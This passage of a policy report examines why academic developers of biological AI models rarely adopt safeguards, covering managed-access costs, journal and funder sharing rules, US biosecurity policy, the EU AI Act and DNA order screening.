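A shared platform could save money on vetting as well as on computers, because one check could admit a researcher to many models. In the example above, if 1,000 researchers each wanted to use ten models, separate level 3 checks by each developer would cost $270,000, while a single round of checks would cost $27,000. Rivera describes a similar "passport" system at the US National Institutes of Health's All of Us program, which holds genomic and medical data. Researchers complete screening and training once instead of applying for every project, and their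 institutions accept responsibility for them by contract.

Feldman and colleagues propose a "know your customer" system in which institutions vet their own researchers. A researcher applies through a university or other employer, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the planned use. The model's host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse models could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts could share lists of excluded users so that someone banned from one platform could not move to another.

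The proposal would spare a small laboratory from judging strangers, but universities would need staff to handle requests from their own researchers. The host would still have to decide which institutions to trust, screen the model's outputs and look for suspicious patterns of use. Feldman and colleagues concede that a malicious researcher with a real university post, or a state that sets up a front institution, could still gain access.

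Developers would still have objections to managed access if hosting were free. Rivera thinks it is the wrong measure for current biological models because nobody has clearly defined the threats it should prevent and because it makes models harder to adapt. Some hosts let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, which would partly address the concern about adaptation.

### Universities that already run servers

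Some university groups offer their tools through public servers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lack the resources for hosting. Curtis and colleagues say that protein designers already put tools on web servers, or on platforms such as Google Colab, to reach scientists who lack the necessary computers. Colab runs the software on Google's machines, so it costs the laboratory very little. But a Colab notebook usually loads weights that anyone can download, and gives the developer no control over who uses the model.

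Galaxy, a free service for analyzing biological data that university groups help to run, is a closer comparison. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees praised it for making tools available to more people. Carter and Butchello also list Galaxy's online programming notebooks among the services that check a user's institutional affiliation. A university-backed service can therefore do the kind of basic check NTI recommends at level 2, though a single laboratory lacks an established organization like the one behind Galaxy.

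A group that already has a server has covered the largest costs in the example budget. Legal advice, monitoring and level 2 checks would add about $18,000 a year, or 7% of a $250,000 grant. With level 3 checks instead, the added cost would be about $41,000, or 16%. The group would also have some initial work to add accounts and a registration form. Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought simple registration would be little trouble for users. Level 2 checks therefore look affordable for these groups, while level 3 checks would probably need outside money.

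Vetting users would achieve little, however, if the group also published the weights, since anyone who failed the check could download the model. To make the check worthwhile, the group would have to keep the weights private and accept the consequences for publication, which more money for servers would not remove.

Server costs also can't explain why university groups so rarely report safeguards that don't need a server. Before releasing Protein Set Transformer, a model for studying viruses, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison calculated what share of the viruses in its training data infect humans and other mammals. They also counted how many sequences were on official watchlists and asked independent experts to consider the model's possible effects. Curtis and colleagues cite this review as one of the few examples they knew of. Such a review requires mainly some staff time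 and a few willing experts, far less than a full risk assessment. Yet hardly any of the biological models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment of any kind.

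## Journals, reproducibility and the pressure to publish openly

A university group that keeps its model weights on a server instead of releasing them may find its paper harder to publish and less often cited. Academic careers depend on publishing papers and on other scientists using the work, so researchers have an incentive to release their models openly.

Much of the evidence on how this pressure affects biosecurity comes from the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a two-day workshop in April 2025. The US National Science Foundation sponsored the workshop, and 250 people from universities, companies, government and scientific publishing took part. The proceedings summarize what individual participants said, rather than survey results or findings the group agreed on.

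### How academic credit rewards open release

University researchers first get credit for a new model by publishing a paper about it. Reviewers can test the paper's claims most easily if they can run the model. Most journals require authors to release their models or code with the results, Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop. Other laboratories then cite the paper when they use the model, and they are more likely to use one they can download and adapt.

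Protein designers, for example, combine tools from different groups. As Curtis and colleagues describe, RFdiffusion generates the three-dimensional backbone of a new protein, and ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences that could fold into it. AlphaFold 2 can then predict each sequence's structure, so the designer can discard those that would fold into the wrong shape. A laboratory that improves one of these steps can expect citations from researchers who adopt its tool. If designers had to apply for access and send thousands of candidates to a server, many would probably choose an open alternative.

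Participants at the National Academies workshop said that scientists get no credit for deciding not to publish risky work or for raising concerns about other people's work, and that many institutions don't encourage research that may never be published. Excluding viral data from training can also reduce the credit developers get, because a model that is weaker on viruses will look worse in any comparison that includes them.

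Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, suggested rewarding caution by letting researchers formally register a risk analysis with their funder, institution or a preprint server, and list it on their résumés. This would take little effort and would not conflict with any journal's sharing rules.

Journals are only one source of the pressure. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that developers may release a model before they submit a paper, when they post a preprint, or later. Developers who publish their weights with a preprint do so before any journal can require it. They probably want early users and recognition for being first. Changing journals' rules would therefore remove an obstacle for laboratories that want to restrict a model, but would give the others no reason to restrict theirs.

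### What journals require

*Science* expects authors to share the data and code behind their results. Its editor Valda Vinson told the National Academies workshop that publishers allow exceptions for intellectual property, privacy and biosecurity. Editors often decide that intellectual property isn't a sufficient reason for an exception, and authors who keep their code proprietary generally still have to release their data. Privacy exceptions cover information such as identifiable patient records and the locations of endangered species, and authors may only need to remove the identifying details. Editors handle biosecurity case by case and usually consult several experts on borderline cases, but Vinson said of journals in general that "we don't really have a good general solution".

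As of 2025, *Nature* similarly required authors to make data and code promptly available to readers and to declare any restrictions on submission. Its editors could also seek advice on security risks. The journal has made exceptions, most famously when it published AlphaFold 3 without code or weights.

Since 2021, *PLOS Computational Biology* has required authors to share the code behind their results unless legal or ethical restrictions prevent it. Feilim Mac Gabhann, who represented the journal at the workshop, said that 98% of published studies share code. That figure is plausible for a journal with such a rule but surely too high for science as a whole.

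NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is more flexible. As of 2025, authors had to state on a checklist whether they were releasing their data and code, but they could answer no and explain why. The checklist also had a question about the safeguards they had put in place for any model with a high risk of misuse. Authors could therefore restrict a model and still have their paper accepted.

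These rules were mostly written for data and code, so how they apply to model weights is debatable. A developer who wants to withhold the weights of a risky protein model cannot be sure that an editor will agree. Editors have made different decisions about other kinds of research. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled that an editor at *Science* once received a paper on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. With no specific policy to follow, the editor consulted experts and federal law enforcement and decided to limit what the journal published. A *Nature* editor decided not to limit publication of work on making opiates in yeast.

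Oye thought this kind of discussion worked reasonably well as long as the editor and authors were trustworthy. But a graduate student who needs to publish a paper can't be sure how the negotiation will turn out, and can avoid it by releasing everything.

Journals have less power over researchers who want to share too much. They can only accept or reject a paper, and participants at the National Academies workshop noted that rejected authors can go elsewhere. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that gives risky papers an extra review. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said the society had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. He considers the publication stage far too late to stop dangerous work.

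Preprints are harder still to control. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) describes preprint servers such as bioRxiv as prioritizing rapid, unrestricted sharing. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv screens submissions for dangerous material but needs more resources and a better way of knowing what to worry about. RAND has since published *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) because institutions lack clear guidance on what to disclose. For now, journals do more to make cautious laboratories share their models than to stop careless ones from releasing theirs.

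### The scientific case for openness

Many protein designers object to closed models because other scientists can't check them. Some of the designers whose views Curtis and colleagues collected said that journals give companies publicity and undermine reproducibility when they publish models without their code or weights. Outsiders can use a server to compare a model's predictions with new experiments, but they can't confirm that the server runs the model described in the paper. They would also need to know what was in the training data to find out whether the model had memorized the proteins it was tested on.

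Much later research also needs access to a model's internals. AlphaFold, for example, predicts structures from sequences, but protein designers found a way to run the process in reverse. They start with a trial sequence, have AlphaFold predict its structure, and measure how far the prediction is from the structure they want. They then use backpropagation, working backward through the model's calculations to find which changes to the sequence would reduce the error, and repeat these steps many times. Backpropagation requires the model weights, so a server that returned only predicted structures would not be enough.

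A participant at the National Academies workshop used the same example, AlphaFold, to argue for caution. Its developers might not have foreseen that people would use it to design proteins, so a risk assessment made before release could miss an important capability. If someone discovers such a use after the weights are published, the developer can't recall them.

Supporters of openness also say that it speeds up research, including research on defenses. Curtis and colleagues say that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face have sped up the development of new methods and brought the tools to scientists without computing expertise. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that restrictions have drawbacks too. Gronvall attributed gaps in knowledge about H5N1 influenza, which was then spreading in birds and cows, partly to how difficult research on the virus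 had become.

Researchers who withhold a model for safety may also face suspicion. Curtis and colleagues surveyed protein designers at a conference and then online. Most respondents did not find the safety reasons that developers had given for restricting protein design tools credible. The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent the field. Even so, a young researcher could reasonably worry that colleagues would see a restricted model as an attempt to keep rivals out.

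The need to check published results is a strong argument for sharing a model's weights, but it does not require giving them to everyone. Reviewers and a few independent laboratories could check most claims if they had full access. Imperiale pointed out that scientists already restrict access to data on human subjects. Carter and Butchello want developers, whenever possible, to accept peer review and attempts to reproduce results as legitimate reasons for access.

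The argument from reuse is harder to answer because nobody can predict who will find a new use for a model. No applicant could have proposed running AlphaFold in reverse on an access form before somebody thought of it. This is a good reason to publish the weights of the many models with little potential for misuse. For a model that could help someone make a virus more transmissible, restricting access may be worth the loss of some unexpected uses, especially since the developer can always release the weights later. Gitter similarly favored openness by default, with controlled access for specific needs, and added that researchers should consider early whether some very risky projects are worth doing at all.

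### Negotiating what to withhold

The organizations that NTI interviewed had already run into journals' rules, and several described negotiating with publishers over which data or tools they could release in full and which needed more careful control. Carter and Butchello conclude that requirements from most journals and many funders leave developers of restricted tools with fewer places to publish.

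The clearest case is the national laboratory that models epidemics for federal agencies. Other groups have published epidemic models openly, but the laboratory thought its own was riskier because it includes detailed information about American geography and population. Its government sponsor told it to restrict access, which spared the laboratory a difficult decision. Agencies request a scenario, the laboratory runs it, and staff explain the results in briefings. Some journals will publish findings without the model itself, but the group said its publishing options were very limited.

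The laboratory could accept this because its sponsor wants briefings more than papers. A university group that made the same choice would lose much of what it needs to win its next grant and help its students find jobs. The case suggests that a developer's dependence on publishing matters more than whether it is a company. However, this is only one case, and it involves an epidemic model rather than a biological AI model that designs proteins or DNA.

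A journal willing to publish a restricted study may still take a long time to agree on the details. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience described the review of a study by Twist and Microsoft. Reviewers disagreed widely about the risk because some were willing to tolerate more of it than others. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. A small university group would find it hard to plan around such a process.

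### The Microsoft study and IBBIS

Microsoft's work with DNA companies also led to the best example of a journal accepting restricted access. The researchers used AI protein design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins such as the toxin ricin and found that some of the new versions got past the software that DNA companies use to screen orders. *Science* published the study in October 2025. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to the sensitive data and code.

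Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an access system that divides material into tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the request is legitimate and relevant. Before receiving anything, approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

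IBBIS can declassify material if the risk falls, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the program permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before.

A university laboratory would benefit considerably from a similar arrangement. It could publish in a major journal without releasing everything, and it would not have to judge strangers' applications for access itself. The controls would also stay in place after the students who built the model had left. Reviewers and other scientists with a good reason could still check the work, which would address much of the concern about reproducibility.

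Few laboratories could set up such an arrangement alone. Microsoft and its partners worked confidentially for 10 months on methods and fixes for the screening software, and consulted government agencies and international biosecurity organizations about what to publish. Most laboratories have neither those contacts nor the money for an endowment. In the earlier example, a group that used a free hosting site spent $12,500 a year on legal advice and checking 1,000 applicants. To cover that, an endowment that paid out 4% a year would need about $310,000, which is more than the group's annual grant of $250,000. An arrangement with only a few dozen applicants would need a smaller endowment, but it would still require the legal work.

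The arrangement also suits Microsoft's study better than it would suit a popular model. The study produced a fixed set of data and code, which only specialists in DNA screening are likely to need. A protein design model may have thousands of users, who expect updates and often need to run it on someone else's computers. The committee would also have little control over a model once someone had downloaded it.

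An ordinary university laboratory could therefore use an arrangement like this for an occasional high-risk model, if someone else paid for it and a journal agreed in advance. The study's danger was also unusually obvious, because its data showed which disguised toxins could escape detection. An editor might be less willing to make an exception for a general protein model whose risks are uncertain.

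Journals could make the arrangement more widely available. One participant in NTI's project suggested that they create or support managed access platforms for the models and data they publish. In its slides for the National Academies' workshop *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), NTI asks publishers to include options between fully open and fully closed in their policies. A written policy would help most before training begins, when a group can still plan to host the model on a server or exclude data. A group that learns only at submission that a journal will accept restricted weights may already have published its weights with a preprint.

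### Developers who can do without a journal

A company can avoid this problem by not submitting a paper. Several participants at the National Academies workshop said that researchers in industry have little incentive to publish in traditional journals and more freedom to decide what to share. Gitter described developers who post their models and results on their own websites and "don't care about publications". A company can announce a model in a blog post, keep the weights private and still earn money from it. A blog post would help members of a university group much less than a paper when they applied for jobs or grants.

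Many companies publish because papers bring scientific credibility and help them recruit. They sometimes publish on terms that protect their models, as with AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. *Science* published ESM3 although EvolutionaryScale openly released only a smaller version. Editors may be more flexible with famous companies than with ordinary university groups, but a few prominent papers can't show this unless we also know how often editors refused similar requests. Companies do have an advantage in negotiating with journals, since they can decline to publish and still have a product to sell.

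A company that doesn't depend on journals can still be careless about biosecurity. Sean Ekins, who runs a small drug discovery company, told the National Academies workshop about using the company's AI model to design molecules similar to the nerve agent VX for a conference presentation. Ekins said, "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," but had no training in dual-use research and had not assessed the risks.

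## What funders and laws require

Funding conditions and laws seem to explain little of the difference in safeguards, because they place little obligation on university laboratories to publish model weights or on companies to protect theirs. Ekins could be the only overseer because the company paid for its own research. University laboratories mostly depend on grants, which come with conditions about sharing the results. Large research funders push grant-holders toward openness but allow exceptions. The EU and US rules that come closest to covering biological AI models mostly do not apply to them.

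### What grant-holders have to share

Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes a condition of the grant. Researchers should share the data others need to check their findings by the time they publish or the grant ends. They can limit sharing for ethical, legal or technical reasons, for example because patients did not consent to it. NIH encourages researchers to release their code but does not generally require it.

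The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other kinds of academic science, has a similar rule. In its 2024 proposal guide, NSF tells grant-holders to share their primary data within a reasonable time and encourages them to share software. It may make exceptions to protect the people a study involves, the validity of the results or the investigators' legitimate interests.

The British charity Wellcome has stricter rules on sharing code. Its *Data, software and materials management and sharing policy* requires researchers to release the data behind a publication when it comes out, along with any original software that others need to repeat the analysis. But Wellcome accepts limits on sharing to protect privacy, develop intellectual property or "mitigate misuse", and it asks applicants to consider how others could misuse what they produce.

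Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program, asks for data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grant-holders can withhold data if releasing it would harm their legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or conflict with their other obligations. They must say which tools readers would need to check the results, but only some funding calls require them to provide access to those tools.

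| Funder | Data | Code | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Grant-holders share what others need to check the findings | NIH encourages sharing | Ethical, legal or technical |
| NSF | Grant-holders share primary data | NSF encourages sharing | Protection of people, validity of results, investigators' legitimate interests |
| Wellcome | Grant-holders share what supports a publication | Grant-holders share what others need to repeat the analysis | Privacy, misuse, intellectual property |
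| Horizon Europe | Grant-holders share unless an exception applies | Grant-holders describe the tools, and some calls require access | Legitimate interests, other obligations |

These general rules cover data and software, and it is unclear which of these model weights count as. A laboratory that uses an NIH grant to train a protein model on public sequences may produce little new data, and NIH only encourages it to release the code, so it could probably keep the weights private without breaking the sharing rule. Under a Wellcome grant, the weights would more plausibly count as software that others need to repeat the analysis. The laboratory would then have to release them or argue that the risk of misuse justifies a restriction.

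Wellcome's separate *Open Source Software Grant Condition* (2022) was stricter. It required the grant-holders it covered to put all their source code in a public repository, under a license that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. That definition rules out licenses that exclude particular people or uses, so a laboratory could not have limited its code to vetted users. The laboratory might still have kept its model weights private, since they aren't source code.

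Rules can differ even within one funder. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, is made up of several councils. Its Medical Research Council counts algorithms, code and software as data in UKRI's *Data sharing policy*, whereas its biology council, BBSRC, removed software from its own data-sharing policy until it could write separate guidance. In October, UKRI (2026) published a single policy for all its councils, with general expectations for software. This should reduce such differences, but the policy applies only to funding opportunities that open from April 1, 2027.

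Carter and Butchello are right that many funders' requirements make things harder for developers of restricted tools, but the written rules allow more restriction than many researchers may realize. Unlike a laboratory that plans to publish everything, however, one that wants to restrict access has to ask for an exception. It may need to make its case in the grant application, before it has trained the model or knows what the model can do, and to reviewers who are used to rewarding openness.

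Wellcome will pay justified costs of managing and sharing research outputs if applicants ask for them at the start, and its policy provides for managed access where a project requires it. A group could try to budget for the restricted server from the earlier example, at about $81,000 a year, but the payments would probably end with the grant.

### US policy on purely computational research

The US government has attached biosecurity conditions to research on dangerous pathogens for more than a decade. It wrote them for laboratories that handle living agents, and successive policies have barely regulated purely computational (*in silico*) research.

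The May 2024 policy covered dual-use research of concern and experiments that could produce more dangerous pandemic pathogens. It did not bind researchers who worked only on computers. *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (Alex John London, 2025) describes the policy's section of voluntary guidance for research that fell outside its requirements but might still pose a risk. Universities and institutes could choose to oversee such work.

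At least one research institution went beyond the federal minimum. The Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), the internal rules of a biomedical research institute in Michigan, covers purely computational approaches to dual-use research. It acknowledges that the federal policy did not apply to such work and that the government only encouraged oversight of it. One small institute is weak evidence of what universities did in general.

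In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful, and called for a new policy to replace the 2024 one. In their 2025 workshop proceedings, the National Academies already described the 2024 policy as rescinded. The order removed a recommendation for developers of biological AI models, not a requirement.

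The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", for example because it takes place in a country on the government's list.

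Suppose a university group trains a model on viral genomes and uses it to design a virus that could escape existing vaccines. The policy does not prohibit the project as long as the work is entirely computational and involves no partners of concern. If the group then asks for federal money to make the virus in the laboratory, the policy applies in full, and the government would probably refuse to fund the experiment. The policy controls the step from design to physical organism, but it does not restrict who else can use the model in the meantime.

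The policy may still create some paperwork for model developers. Scientists who apply for federal life sciences funding must attest in writing whether their project is, or could become, dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so an application to build a protein model would presumably need an attestation. A purely computational project should pass easily, because the policy restricts only research "with a biological agent". Government reviewers can audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no such risk, and an institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a deliberately false one. The attestation requirement gives scientists a reason to think about misuse, but it does not require them to safeguard their models.

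The policy's definition of a research institution includes both universities and companies, and its requirements depend on whether the institution takes federal money for life sciences research. An institution that does must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, including privately funded projects. The government "strongly" encourages other institutions to set up equivalent oversight but does not require them to, although ignoring this advice could affect their chances of federal funding later. Universities are much more likely than companies to depend on federal funding, so the policy puts more obligations on them than on a biotech company that relies on investors' money.

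The policy also doesn't mention model weights, so it treats an open-weight model the same as one on a private server. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with the outright ban on funding for the most dangerous experiments. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help people make harmful pathogens but also encouraged developers to release open-weight models. Together, the two documents give laboratories little reason to withhold their weights.

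Some details may change as agencies implement the policy. They had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. NIH told grant-holders in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already paused would stay paused until it set its own requirements. A separate biosafety policy that NIH (2026) proposed in August would also be a condition of funding, but it concerns laboratory biomedical research involving biohazards, so it would seem not to cover a group that only trains models.

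### Funders that set biosecurity conditions

NIH and NSF do not appear to require grant-holders to add safeguards to biological AI models. Grant-holders can still write a risk assessment, leave viral sequences out of the training data or consult outside experts without breaking any of the sharing rules above. Only restricting access to the results conflicts with those rules.

CEPI, the vaccine funder, has gone furthest in setting conditions. In its form *AI tool risk identification* (February 2, 2026), CEPI asks applicants to assess the risks of any AI tool they want it to fund, including biological AI models, language models, and agents that combine the two. Applicants use a scale of 1 to 4 to score how much the tool would help an expert cause harm and how far it would lower the barrier for someone without training. They also score how independently the tool operates and whether its benefits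 outweigh its risks.

Applicants then describe their safeguards, such as filtered training data, restricted access or testing by outsiders. Anyone who plans to make a tool fully open source has to justify the decision, whereas scientists usually have to justify withholding something.

CEPI can reject the proposal, ask for more information or approve it with extra oversight. If a tool's risk is high or uncertain, CEPI may require evaluation by outside experts and, where necessary, managed access. It may also pay for work to reduce the risk. A university group with a CEPI grant could therefore have both a duty to restrict its model and some money to do so, which is rare for academic developers.

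Applicants score their own tools, so the form depends heavily on their honesty and expertise. It sets no score above which CEPI must require managed access, so much also depends on CEPI's reviewers. Carter and Olsen acknowledge that the reviewers have little established practice to guide them. CEPI has asked RAND to identify ways people could misuse CEPI's own AI platform, which may eventually give the reviewers more concrete guidance.

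The conditions also reach only a small part of the field. In a checklist issued in April, CEPI (2026) tells award-holders to complete the AI form if they use or develop tools that predict or modify viral sequences. Most protein design groups do neither and have no CEPI funding. In *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, CEPI says it is starting with new awards while it works with existing partners, so some older projects may not have faced the same questions.

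CEPI and NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact at a conference in Sydney in June 2024 to get other funders to act as well (NTI, *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*). The pledge commits funders to check whether the researchers they support follow good biosecurity practice, put someone in charge of reviews before and after funding, and share their methods with one another (NTI, *Bio Funders Compact*, 2024).

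The other founding signatories were Sentinel Bio, which also paid for Epoch AI's database, and the Global Health Security Fund. The founders did not include NIH, NSF, Wellcome or UKRI, which support far more academic biology. Each signatory writes its own plan for carrying out the pledge, so joining the compact does not by itself place a condition on any AI model. According to NTI's *Biological research funders prioritize stronger biosecurity and biosafety practices*, the founding funders have discussed AI design tools and agreed on the need for fair access and responsible use. But judging by HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*, the guidance NTI later released mainly covers projects with infectious agents, toxins and other hazardous materials.

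Wellcome has set its own conditions independently of the compact. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* explicitly covers computational and AI research that could pose a risk. The organizations it funds must show that they have considered how to use such technologies, including AI biological design tools, responsibly. Researchers must assess each project's risks before they begin and report any significant change. Wellcome will also pay for staff to manage biological risks if the institution has none. A university could meet these conditions with a careful risk assessment and still publish its model's weights, but even this would be a considerable change because so few developers document a risk assessment.

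UKRI is moving in the same direction. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, lists unrestricted access to certain predictive and computational technologies as an example of misuse risk. Applicants must weigh the benefits and risks when they plan a project, and UKRI may add conditions to a grant or ask for a formal risk assessment. Two of its councils announced the change, and a new question on UKRI's application form from early 2026, in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*.

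UKRI still expects researchers to follow its open research policies once they have dealt with these risks. A laboratory that wants to restrict a risky model may find the statement useful mainly for defending that decision. The laboratory can cite it when an editor or colleague asks why the weights aren't public, much as the national laboratory with the epidemic model could cite its government sponsor.

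### The EU AI Act

Privately funded companies can ignore these grant conditions, so only legislation could bind them. The most obvious candidate is the EU AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers, and EU guidance lists biological weapons among them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the act does not appear to regulate ESM3, a biological foundation model, in any meaningful way.

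It is unclear whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act. Such a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate proteins, predict their structures and suggest their functions, which might be enough if a range of tasks within biology counts. An explanatory passage in the act also suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the way ESM3 was, should qualify, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters.

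However, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. As a rough test, they treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasoned that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and it listed models of weather patterns or physical systems as examples outside the definition. ESM3 generates proteins, so it fails the test however much computing went into training it.

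If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission could also declare that it poses a systemic risk. General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations receive this classification automatically, but the Commission can designate smaller ones based on their capabilities. The act lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs relevant to that decision, but the Commission can make it only for models that already qualify as general-purpose.

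Qureshi and colleagues probably overstate how close the openly released version comes to meeting the Commission's test. They give its training computation as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the 10^23 threshold. A common estimate for this type of model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small units of data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21. The model would have had to train on all the data about 15 times to reach even 10^23. Their figure fits the largest version of ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The open version therefore probably fails the Commission's test on computing as well as on language.

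The act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university laboratory that shares a protein model with other scientists could try to rely on this exemption, but its position would be less clear if companies used the model to develop products. A company that sells access to its model would have a much weaker claim.

A narrower exemption covers developers who publish a general-purpose model, including its weights and architecture, under a free and open-source license. They do not have to provide some of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk, so a developer could not avoid the duty to reduce that risk by publishing the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license that allows only noncommercial use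 does not count as open source, which would exclude some academic licenses.

Qureshi and colleagues propose several ways to bring biological models under EU law. The quickest is for the Commission to designate ESM3 under the existing act, preferably while revising its guidelines so that they no longer require a model to handle language. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could change them without new legislation. Parliament and the member states could amend the act so that a model can pose a systemic risk without being general-purpose, but this would take much longer. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, which do not currently list the models' weights or software.

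Any of these changes might at first widen the gap in safeguards between companies and universities. The largest biological models would be the most likely to be covered, and the research exemption would apply to some academic developers. If EvolutionaryScale had to restrict ESM3 while a university laboratory could publish a smaller model with a similar dangerous capability, companies would report more safeguards without being any more concerned about misuse.

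### The US reporting rule that lapsed

The United States briefly had a rule that specifically covered biological models. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required companies developing certain powerful AI models to tell the government their training plans, the results of safety tests and how they protected the model weights. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

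By the figures above, the largest version of ESM3 was about ten times over the biological threshold, and the open version was probably well below it. The order would have covered the model that EvolutionaryScale kept on its server but not the one that anyone could download. Most university models were far too small to qualify, and this reporting duty applied to companies anyway.

Even a company above the threshold did not have to filter its data or restrict its users. Having to report test results might have encouraged some firms to run tests, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so it can't explain what companies have done with models they began developing after that.

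### Whether rules explain the difference

The law doesn't explain much about why companies have adopted safeguards, because it has almost never required them. No law required Google DeepMind to restrict AlphaFold 3, and the 2023 executive order required EvolutionaryScale at most to report on ESM3. Companies may have acted early because they expected regulation, but other explanations, such as commercial secrecy, don't depend on the law.

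Funders' rules explain slightly more about university laboratories. A laboratory with a Wellcome grant must justify keeping its software from other scientists, while a privately funded company does not have to justify this to anyone. The requirement could discourage managed access, particularly among young researchers who don't want to argue with a funder. It can't explain why so few laboratories exclude dangerous data or publish a risk assessment, since neither conflicts with a duty to share.

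Funders' lack of biosecurity conditions may matter more than their sharing rules. Laboratories do many tedious things because funders require them, and until recently almost no funder required safeguards for AI models. The conditions that CEPI and UKRI began using in early 2026 offer a way to test this, though they came too late to affect most of the models in Epoch AI's database. If university groups with CEPI or UKRI grants report safeguards noticeably more often than similar groups with NIH grants, the lack of a requirement was probably part of the reason for the low rate of adoption. If they don't, the developers may not believe that their models are dangerous.

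## The view that most academic models need no safeguards

Many protein designers think their models are unlikely to help anyone cause serious harm, so they see little reason to restrict them. If most academic developers agree, safeguards are rare because developers judge the risk to be low, and free servers or more flexible journals would not make safeguards much more common.

Curtis and colleagues set out much of the case for this view in their 2024 comment to the US government. They accept that people could misuse biological AI models and want somebody to evaluate the few models most likely to be dangerous. They object to restrictions imposed before there is evidence of a risk. They also object to the cost of access controls, but their main arguments would apply even if safeguards were free.

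### Screening DNA orders instead of restricting models

A protein design is only a string of letters in a file. To make the protein, a scientist usually orders DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells. The biodesign statement of March 2024 therefore calls DNA manufacturing a key checkpoint, and two of its ten commitments concern screening DNA orders. Rivera reports that several protein designers at the January 2025 follow-up workshop argued that a model's output is not itself a hazard, and that scientists have to make and test many designs to find one that works.

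Screening has one clear advantage over safeguards on models because a DNA company can check an order whichever model produced the design, even one released years ago without safeguards. An attacker can avoid a model's safeguards by choosing a model without them.

But screening software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so AI-redesigned proteins can get past it, as some did in Microsoft's study. Rivera cites a miss rate above 10% for several popular tools, which their developers have since updated. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* reports a similar warning from NIST, the US standards agency, about new AI-designed sequences.

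Curtis and colleagues concede that existing tools will get worse at spotting dangerous orders as protein design improves. They suggest predicting whether a new protein would bind to the same target in the body as a known toxin, or training AI models to recognize harmful functions. They say this work lacks funding and propose grants and competitions to speed it up.

Some DNA companies do not screen at all. Screening was still voluntary in the United States in September 2025, according to Rivera. In *Generative AI for Biosciences*, Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that companies opting out cite high costs, technical limits and complexity. Curtis and colleagues think getting every supplier in the world to screen may be more urgent than improving screening software.

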